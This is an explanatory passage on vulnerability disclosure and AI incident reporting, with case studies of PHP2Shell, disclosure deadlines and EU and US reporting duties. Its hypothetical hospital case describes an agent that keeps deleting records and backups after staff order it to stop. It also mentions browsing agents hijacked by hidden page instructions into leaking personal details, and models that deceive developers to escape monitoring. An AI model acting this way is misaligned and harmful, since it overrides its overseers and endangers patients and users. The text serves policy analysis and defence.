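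**If no repair exists,** publication can't speed one up, so in this model secrecy always gives fewer days of exposure unless customers can protect themselves. If a warning persuades 80% of them to switch off the browsing agent, the average customer is exposed for 73 days in the first year. Under secrecy, the average is 59 days if p is 0.1% and 269 if p is 1%. The company should therefore warn people about an unrepairable flaw when they can do something about it and attackers will probably find it soon.

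If several developers' agents share the flaw, more attackers are likely to be looking for it. For example, if five developers' agents have it and the attackers targeting each agent have a separate 0.1% chance of finding it each day, the combined daily chance is about 0.5%. Over 90 days of secrecy, attackers would then know about the flaw for an average of about 18 days, compared with 4 if only one developer's agent had it. The developers also finish repairs at different times. If one announces its repair after 10 days but the others need 60, the other developers' customers are exposed for 50 days to attackers who know about the flaw.

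If AI speeds up rediscovery, it may speed up repairs too. When the daily chance of rediscovery, p, rises from 0.1% to 1%, the company has to cut its repair time from 90 days to about 29 to keep exposure at 4 days. So if AI makes attackers ten times as fast at finding flaws, exposure stays roughly the same if defenders repair them three times as fast.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, website owners worldwide had to deal with PHP2Shell, the nickname for two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. If a request exhausted PHP's memory at the wrong moment, PHP could later treat half-finished data as valid. A badly timed error could also leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Both flaws could let a stranger without a password run commands on the server.

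The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the memory fault back to 2024, when a developer noticed it while fixing something else. Nobody could show how to exploit it. The security team decided by consensus, and every fix it considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking older software, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

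On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same cause. OpenAI reported the cause separately on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the fault |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit it |
| 20 October | The flaws' identifying numbers circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches, a day earlier than planned |
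| 25 October | Researchers observe an attack that takes over 25 servers |
| 19 November | News of further patches, including one for an incomplete repair |

Secrecy lasted 71 days, partly because the PHP project publishes source code and other organisations turn it into the software that people install. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a member of the PHP Foundation's security team describes the preparations. The team worked with Linux distributors and large hosting companies, and helped prepare fixes for old PHP versions that the project no longer supports. It also helped firms that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, write rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update.

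These partners agreed to an embargo, a promise to say nothing until a set time. The embargo began to fail in its last two days. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The PHP team couldn't release the patches immediately because it was still packaging them. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) describes a notice in which the team told users to get ready and reserved the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began. Chainguard, a security company that had received the patch in advance, then published repaired software more than six hours before everyone else. An attacker could compare it with the old version and work out what had changed.

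### What the case shows about the model

The attempts of 17 October gave attackers a four-day head start, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Over 71 days of secrecy, the model predicts an average of about 2.5 days of exposure if p is 0.1% and about 20 if p is 1%. Four days is consistent with a low p, but a single case can't establish p. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that the early attackers may have stolen the details or found the bugs themselves. If they stole the details, the embargo failed before the public leak, and the model left out the most important danger.

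The reports of 11 August are better evidence about rediscovery. The vulnerabilities had been in PHP for more than a decade before two teams reported the same cause on the same day. The teams weren't fully independent, because Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme. But attackers can use capable AI models too, so p can jump when a better model comes out. A company that has kept a flaw secret for months should reconsider that decision after every major model release.

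Publishing in August would almost certainly have been worse. The foundation made the repair its top priority and still needed 71 days, so publicity is very unlikely to have produced a sound patch in 10 days. The mistake came in 2024, when nobody set a date for choosing between the imperfect repairs.

The PHP case also shows that exposure doesn't end when a patch appears. Greig cites an estimate by security researchers at Cisco Talos that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had to fix seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

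Even so, there was no wave of mass break-ins. GreyNoise runs decoy servers to attract attacks, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that they recorded about 209,000 attempts between 21 and 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address and a week after the patches. These figures don't give a success rate for real servers, since many attempts may have hit decoys that weren't vulnerable. Many attackers probably also had code that didn't work. Volker Dusch, the team member whom Barnes interviewed, found that several attacks shown off on social media worked only against an altered copy of PHP.

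The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an operation by skilled attackers with suspected links to China, who apparently used AI to help write their tools. They started with about 19,000 firewalls reachable over the internet, narrowed them to 240 promising targets in four countries, and took control of 25 servers, three of which belonged to a network connected with the US government.

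In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the month had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had temporarily limited access to their sites, and hundreds of other websites had gone offline. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, because the alarm led owners to patch or disconnect their servers. Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, but defenders were also lucky because the bugs were hard to exploit.

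### How AI has changed deadlines

Many researchers give a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made this the best-known deadline. In 2021 the team began waiting 30 days after a patch made within the deadline before publishing, so that users had time to install it.

AI makes both periods riskier. *The AI Exploitation Era*, a blog post by the hosting company Pantheon, reports that the researcher Adam Kues found a flaw in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, by having an AI model examine the code. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25. If each such search had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who spent $1,000 on 40 independent searches would have an 87% chance of finding the flaw. Attackers could therefore find such a flaw themselves well before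 90 days of secrecy end.

Withholding details after a patch also protects people for less time than it used to. WordPress released its patch on 17 July 2026. Kues's employer, Searchlight Cyber, published an advisory and a tool to check whether a site was vulnerable, but withheld the full method. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that others posted attack tools within hours, and the finder published the method only afterwards. Real attacks followed within three days, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026).

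Attackers were exploiting Log4Shell within hours of its disclosure in 2021, before AI models could do much of this work. The difficulty of the flaw still matters. Some attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches were released, but GreyNoise's decoys recorded no successful attack until a week after the release. AI seems mainly to have made quick attacks possible on flaws that would once have taken an expert weeks to understand.

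Cutting every deadline to 30 days would be risky. The PHP repair took 71 days, so a 30-day deadline would have exposed most of the web for 41 days before a patch existed. The PHP team also had to handle more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between July and October. A better rule keeps 90 days as an outer limit, requires the vendor to show progress every two weeks, and brings the date forward if a second person finds the flaw.

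A hosted AI system needs different disclosure periods from software that users download. An attacker who downloads a software patch can compare the old code with the new. When a company changes a classifier on its own servers, the attacker sees only that a request that worked yesterday fails today. If the company withholds the attack method after the repair, the method is therefore more likely to stay secret. The company can also restrict a tool within hours, while retraining a model may take months and may not remove the fault.

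The invented company could allow itself 7 days to restrict a faulty tool and 90 days to repair the model or its classifiers. If it has no repair by the deadline, it should publish the risk and any protective steps but withhold the method, because attackers could use it before anyone can block it.

### Degrees of publication for an AI flaw

Suppose the company finds a way to hijack browsing agents that also works on four other developers' products. It has fixed its own agent and must now decide what to make public. The table uses invented inputs to estimate how long the other developers' customers would be exposed.

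| Choice | Attackers' daily chance of getting the method | Time until the others repair it | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | They have it at once | 10 days | 10 days |
| Publication without the working prompt | 1% | 30 days | 4 days |
| Sharing with the other developers only | 0.2% | 30 days | 1 day |
| Silence | 0.1% | Never | 59 days in the first year |

Private sharing is the best choice here, even though it doubles the daily chance that attackers get the method. Silence looks safest on the first day because fewer people know, but it is the worst choice over a year because the other developers never learn that they have a flaw to fix.

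That result depends on how quickly the recipients act. If they take 180 days instead of 30, private sharing leads to about 29 days of exposure, which is worse than full publication. The company should therefore tell them when it will publish a description. It shouldn't threaten to publish the prompt, since that would punish the recipients' customers for the delay.

Full publication has advantages that the table leaves out. Outside researchers can check the claim, test other products and build defences, and customers can see which companies respond. It is the natural choice when the method is already circulating, when it no longer works on any current system, or when the worst result is embarrassing rather than dangerous. It is a bad choice for a method that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one successful attacker could do more harm than all the outside researchers together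 could prevent.

A description of the attack without the prompt gives customers and researchers some of the same benefits. It can include the affected feature, what an attacker could achieve, how often the attack worked, and how people can protect themselves. It should leave out the prompt's wording, where on the page the instructions were hidden, and any failed versions that would help an attacker find a successful one.

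A writer who already knows the method is a poor judge of how much a description of it reveals. The company can test a draft by asking several competent people who haven't seen the method, and AI models, to reproduce it from the draft on an isolated copy of the system. If they succeed in an afternoon, the description is nearly as dangerous as the prompt. A week without success is some evidence that the description is safe to publish, though determined attackers may do better.

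The organisers of the prompt injection competition combined several of these choices by giving developers more detail than the public. A company can also disclose more over time, for example by warning developers on the first day, publishing a description after 30 days and releasing the prompt a year later.

Disclosing flaws in models that people can download requires more caution. The developer can release a corrected version, but can't remove the old one from anyone's computer. Those old copies can't be completely repaired, however long the developer waits. The developer can still warn businesses that run the model, so they can add filters or limit what it can do.

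### A procedure for deciding

The company can work through these steps when it confirms a flaw:

1. Look in the logs for signs that someone has already used it. If someone has, restrict the affected feature and warn the people at risk the same day, because secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from attackers.
2. List everyone who can repair the flaw or shield customers from it, and tell them all on the same day.
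3. Decide whether customers can protect themselves. If they can, tell them how, even if the full explanation has to wait.
4. Estimate the repair time with and without publication, and the chance that attackers will find the flaw first. Useful evidence includes how long the reporter searched, what the search cost, and whether anyone else has reported the same thing.
5. Set a date for publication, and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a leak or an attack. Write the emergency notice now.
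6. Give each recipient the least detail that lets them do their part.
7. Attack the repair with new wordings before announcing it. Then publish an account of what went wrong, and release the method only when it no longer works on any affected system and couldn't help anyone cause mass harm.

The first step decides most of the response to the hotel customer's report. The owner of the hostile page already has a working attack, so the company should act that day to stop the agent from sending personal details to unfamiliar sites. It should also find and warn other customers who visited the page. Other people could still copy the attack, which is a good reason to keep the page's exact text private while other developers test their agents.

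Treating a flaw as secret after dozens of organisations have learned of it is a common error. The PHP team needed its partners, but any of them could have leaked the flaw. A company in that position should have a stopgap ready before it tells more organisations, and should first tell those that need the most time.

Some finders also warn their own customers early. Searchlight told its customers about the WordPress flaw two days before the patch, which protected them sooner but left everyone else relying on all of them to keep quiet. Early warnings should go first to organisations that can protect large numbers of people, whether or not they pay the finder.

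Companies also tend to stop counting the time a repair takes once they release it. They should keep counting until most customers have the repair, which may happen within the hour for a hosted assistant but may never happen for a downloaded model.

If a company keeps a flaw secret for a year and nobody exploits it, the decision may have been sensible or merely lucky. Staff should therefore write down their estimates, including p, when they make the decision. After 20 or 30 cases, they can check how often a second person reported a flaw before the repair was ready. If that happened in half of the cases, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is much less safe than they thought.

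## Reporting incidents to authorities and public databases

A company can usually choose whom to tell about a flaw that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but the main AI reporting laws require it to report some harmful incidents to authorities. The father's question about paracetamol triggers none of these laws because his child wasn't harmed. The hotel customer's leak probably doesn't either, since it exposed only one person's name and home city, but EU privacy law may require the company to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours.

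A hospital that reports a death through the same security form can unknowingly start a legal deadline for the company. If the report arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, most of a 72-hour deadline could already have passed. The form should first ask whether anyone has suffered harm, as FLARE-AI's does, and a "yes" should alert, at any hour, someone who knows these laws.

### Four reporting duties

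Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and emergency care, to report serious incidents. A provider is normally the company that puts the system on the market. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists serious incidents as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

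The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the practical effect of this duty. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Article 73 itself has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed. Until those rules apply, there is hardly anything to report. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed duties.

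Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before the first date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Many governments weren't ready either. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that oversee the Act, according to the news site Forkast. The Commission had to give companies guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September but doesn't seem to have published a final version.

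A second EU duty already applies. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the largest models, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (the law, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines of between two and 15 days. Developers that haven't signed the code still have the legal duty, but have to work out for themselves what counts as undue delay.

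California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that property losses exceed $1 billion, after the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes unsupervised, or evades control
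- loss of control of the model causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can require a report before anyone is harmed. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 wouldn't qualify, so Anthropic's promise to tell officials about significant jailbreaks goes further than California's law.

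New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the act uses the same thresholds and nearly all the same definitions as California's law, but gives developers much less time to report incidents.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
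| Applies | In practice from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who reports | The provider, and sometimes the deployer | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same as California |
| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, including serious security breaches under the code | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Nearly the same as California |
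| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | A national authority or the AI Office | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
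| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security | The same | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt from the public-records law |
| Maximum penalty | National law sets it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In both states, the developer sends the 24-hour warning to whichever police or public safety agency suits the emergency, and must still file the ordinary report. Any developer that trains a large enough model has the same duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the fines for failing to do so.

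### An agent deletes a hospital's records

Suppose the invented company is large enough to fall under all four regimes. It offers the model in California and New York, and a hospital in Lyon uses its agent to tidy patient records.

At 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, the agent starts deleting records and their backups. Staff tell it to stop, but it carries on until nothing is left to restore. The hospital switches to paper and writes to the company at 11 am. At noon on Wednesday, it writes again to say that a patient has died of an allergic reaction to a drug because her doctors couldn't see the warning in her file.

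| Deadline | Regime | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March | EU code | Monday's message about an irreversible disruption of the hospital |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | California and New York | News of the death, if other patients are still in imminent danger |
| Saturday 6 March, noon | New York | News of the death |
| Saturday 13 March | EU code | News of the death, if the first report didn't cover it |
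| Thursday 18 March | California | News of the death |

Article 73 adds no requirements in 2027. A year later it could set the same Wednesday deadline, but only if the agent is high-risk. It probably isn't if it only tidies records, but it probably would be if the hospital also used it to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. If the agent counted as a medical device, however, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

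The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* can also start when the deployer becomes aware of an incident. If the hospital waited until Wednesday to write, the company could have almost no time left to report it. The law firm Freshfields reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours must take over the provider's duties. The hospital's contract should therefore include an emergency number that somebody answers at night.

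The American deadlines depend on the death. On Monday and Tuesday, patients were plainly in danger, but nobody had been hurt. The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Read literally, the state laws start the 24-hour deadline only after someone has been hurt or killed. A sensible company would still call the authorities on Monday.

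The company's lawyers could also argue that it never lost control of the agent. California's law doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that ignores an order to stop seems a clear case. But if an administrator typed "remove all old records" and the agent removed every record made before that morning, it would have followed its instructions, and the company might owe California and New York no report even though a patient had died. The EU rules depend on the harm, so the instruction's wording would make little difference. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns instead of the difficulty of judging consistently how bad an incident in Europe must be to count as serious.

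If the same thing happened at a hospital in Ohio and nobody was hurt, none of the four regimes would require a report, even if the hospital closed for a week.

The invented company shouldn't spend the first two days settling these arguments. It can send all the authorities the same short account by Wednesday and correct it later, since all four regimes allow an incomplete first report. California and New York ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

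But repairs can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later work on the causes. The company should switch off the deletion tool on Monday morning, but save the logs, the system prompt and the exact model version before its engineers change anything else.

### What regulators can pass on

California's short form gives attackers little to work with, because a statement such as "our agent deleted a hospital's records after staff told it to stop" doesn't show how to make another agent do the same. A full technical report might, so the company should send the reproduction steps only when an official asks for them and can explain who will read them.

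Because the reports are exempt from public-records laws, a journalist, or an attacker posing as one, can't use those laws to demand a report from the state. But California's agency may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and it must "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets when it does. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows the New York office to consider those risks but doesn't require it to. A state exemption doesn't control what a federal agency does with its copy. Both laws explicitly limit which staff can see reports about a developer's internal use of its models, but neither sets the same limit for ordinary incident reports.

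Confidentiality makes it harder for others to learn from an incident. Cal OES, California's emergency office, accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal. It must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It must also publish a yearly summary from January 2027, and New York must do the same from January 2028. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, points out that California's summary will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

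Anonymity is hard to preserve when so few companies train models this large. Readers would soon identify the company if the summary mentioned a hospital in Lyon, but another hospital with a similar agent would learn nothing useful from "one incident, loss of control" alone. Neither state law requires the agency to warn other developers, so a company that has reported an incident to the government still has to warn its competitors and customers itself.

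The deletion shows why one rule for all incidents works badly. No attacker was involved, and a public account of how the agent misread its task would help hospitals far more than criminals. But a report about stolen model weights may describe a vulnerability that has not been fixed. Agencies could publish detailed accounts of accidents soon after the flaw is fixed, while keeping the methods used in attacks secret.

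### Why companies may stay silent

A company that reports an incident gives regulators, and possibly the victims' lawyers, a dated statement of what it knew. Suppose the invented company expects a report to add $5 million to what it pays in court over the hospital death. California can fine it at most $1 million for not reporting, so the fine alone wouldn't make reporting worthwhile even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's penalty for general-purpose models is a much stronger deterrent. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a 5% chance of paying that costs €15 million on average.

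This arithmetic leaves out the damage to a company if its concealment becomes public, which may be the greater deterrent. California makes exposure more likely by protecting employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates.

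Lawmakers have also tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure a company about regulators, but it may not stop a patient's family from using the facts in court. In New York, the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to state the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated company has modified its model. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as a way to reduce the threat of liability. The concession is sensible because a developer often can't see what a customer has done to its model, but it also gives the developer an excuse for a vague report.

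### Databases built from the news

Public databases cover much smaller harms than reporting laws do. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects accounts of harm and near-harm involving AI. Anyone can submit one, usually with a link to a news article, and editors decide whether to include it. They file all the articles about one event under a single number, so a failure with 50 articles counts as one incident.

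The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends on the press even more. Its software scans news from around the world for articles that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards, and groups them by event. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work, which would eventually let researchers compare official reports with press coverage.

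Both collections are much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. Suppose AI agents wrongly delete businesses' files 1,000 times a year and newspapers cover 1% of cases, while 100 faked videos of politicians appear and newspapers cover half. A database built from the news would contain 10 deletions and 50 fakes, although deletions are ten times as common. A sudden rise in entries may also mean only that one dramatic case has made editors interested in similar ones.

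The press rarely reports ordinary mistakes inside a company. The Lyon hospital would probably make the news because a patient died, but a clinic that lost a week of appointments wouldn't. The invented company can correct some of this bias by submitting its own incidents after repairing the fault. Each submission should give the product, harm, cause and remedy, and leave out any method that still works on someone else's system.

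### The alerts promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration, also known as the Paris Call, in which they promised to warn each other faster. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Early press reports counted six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

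The signatories call rapid alert systems essential. They want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, and to use a common system for classifying incidents. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two groups. This would fill the gap in the state laws, because another developer could hear about the Lyon deletion while its own agents were still running.

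But the declaration doesn't set up an alert system. It names no office to receive warnings and sets no deadline for sending them, and the signatories commit only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, which seems right for the alerts. The declaration is more definite in promising that governments will offer confidential channels for employees and others who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

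### The comparison with aviation

People who want better AI incident reporting often point to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA's pilots.

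The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it around 100,000 a year. NASA's analysts can phone the person who sent a report for details. They then remove the names and publish what others can learn. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days, though accidents and crimes are excluded.

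AI developers could also have a neutral body receive reports. An engineer who caught an agent about to delete a customer's files might tell that body what she wouldn't tell a regulator, and it could warn other companies without naming hers. None of the four legal regimes would normally collect her report, because nobody was hurt. California's protection for employees wouldn't help much either, since it covers catastrophic risks and violations of the law.

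The FAA can offer to protect a pilot's licence if she reports an incident, because it controls that licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, but she fears her employer, which may treat her account as a trade secret. The employer in turn fears lawsuits that no regulator can waive. An AI reporting scheme would therefore need laws that protect both the employee and the contents of the report.

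Pilots' reports of near misses also seldom help anyone attack an aircraft. A newsletter can safely report that two runway signs look alike, but publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. NASA's practice of publishing reports widely would therefore suit accidents like the one in Lyon better than attacks.

Reports also stay useful for longer in aviation than in AI. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report from five years ago may still describe a cockpit in use today. An AI company may replace its model within months, and a warning about the old model may not apply to the new one. The recipient would have to ask developers to repeat important tests on each new model.

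Aviation also has separate investigators for accidents. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause and publishes its conclusions, even if they embarrass the airline or the FAA. California and New York have created recipients for AI reports but no such investigator. Article 73 leaves the first investigation to the provider, which for the death in Lyon would be the company that built the agent.
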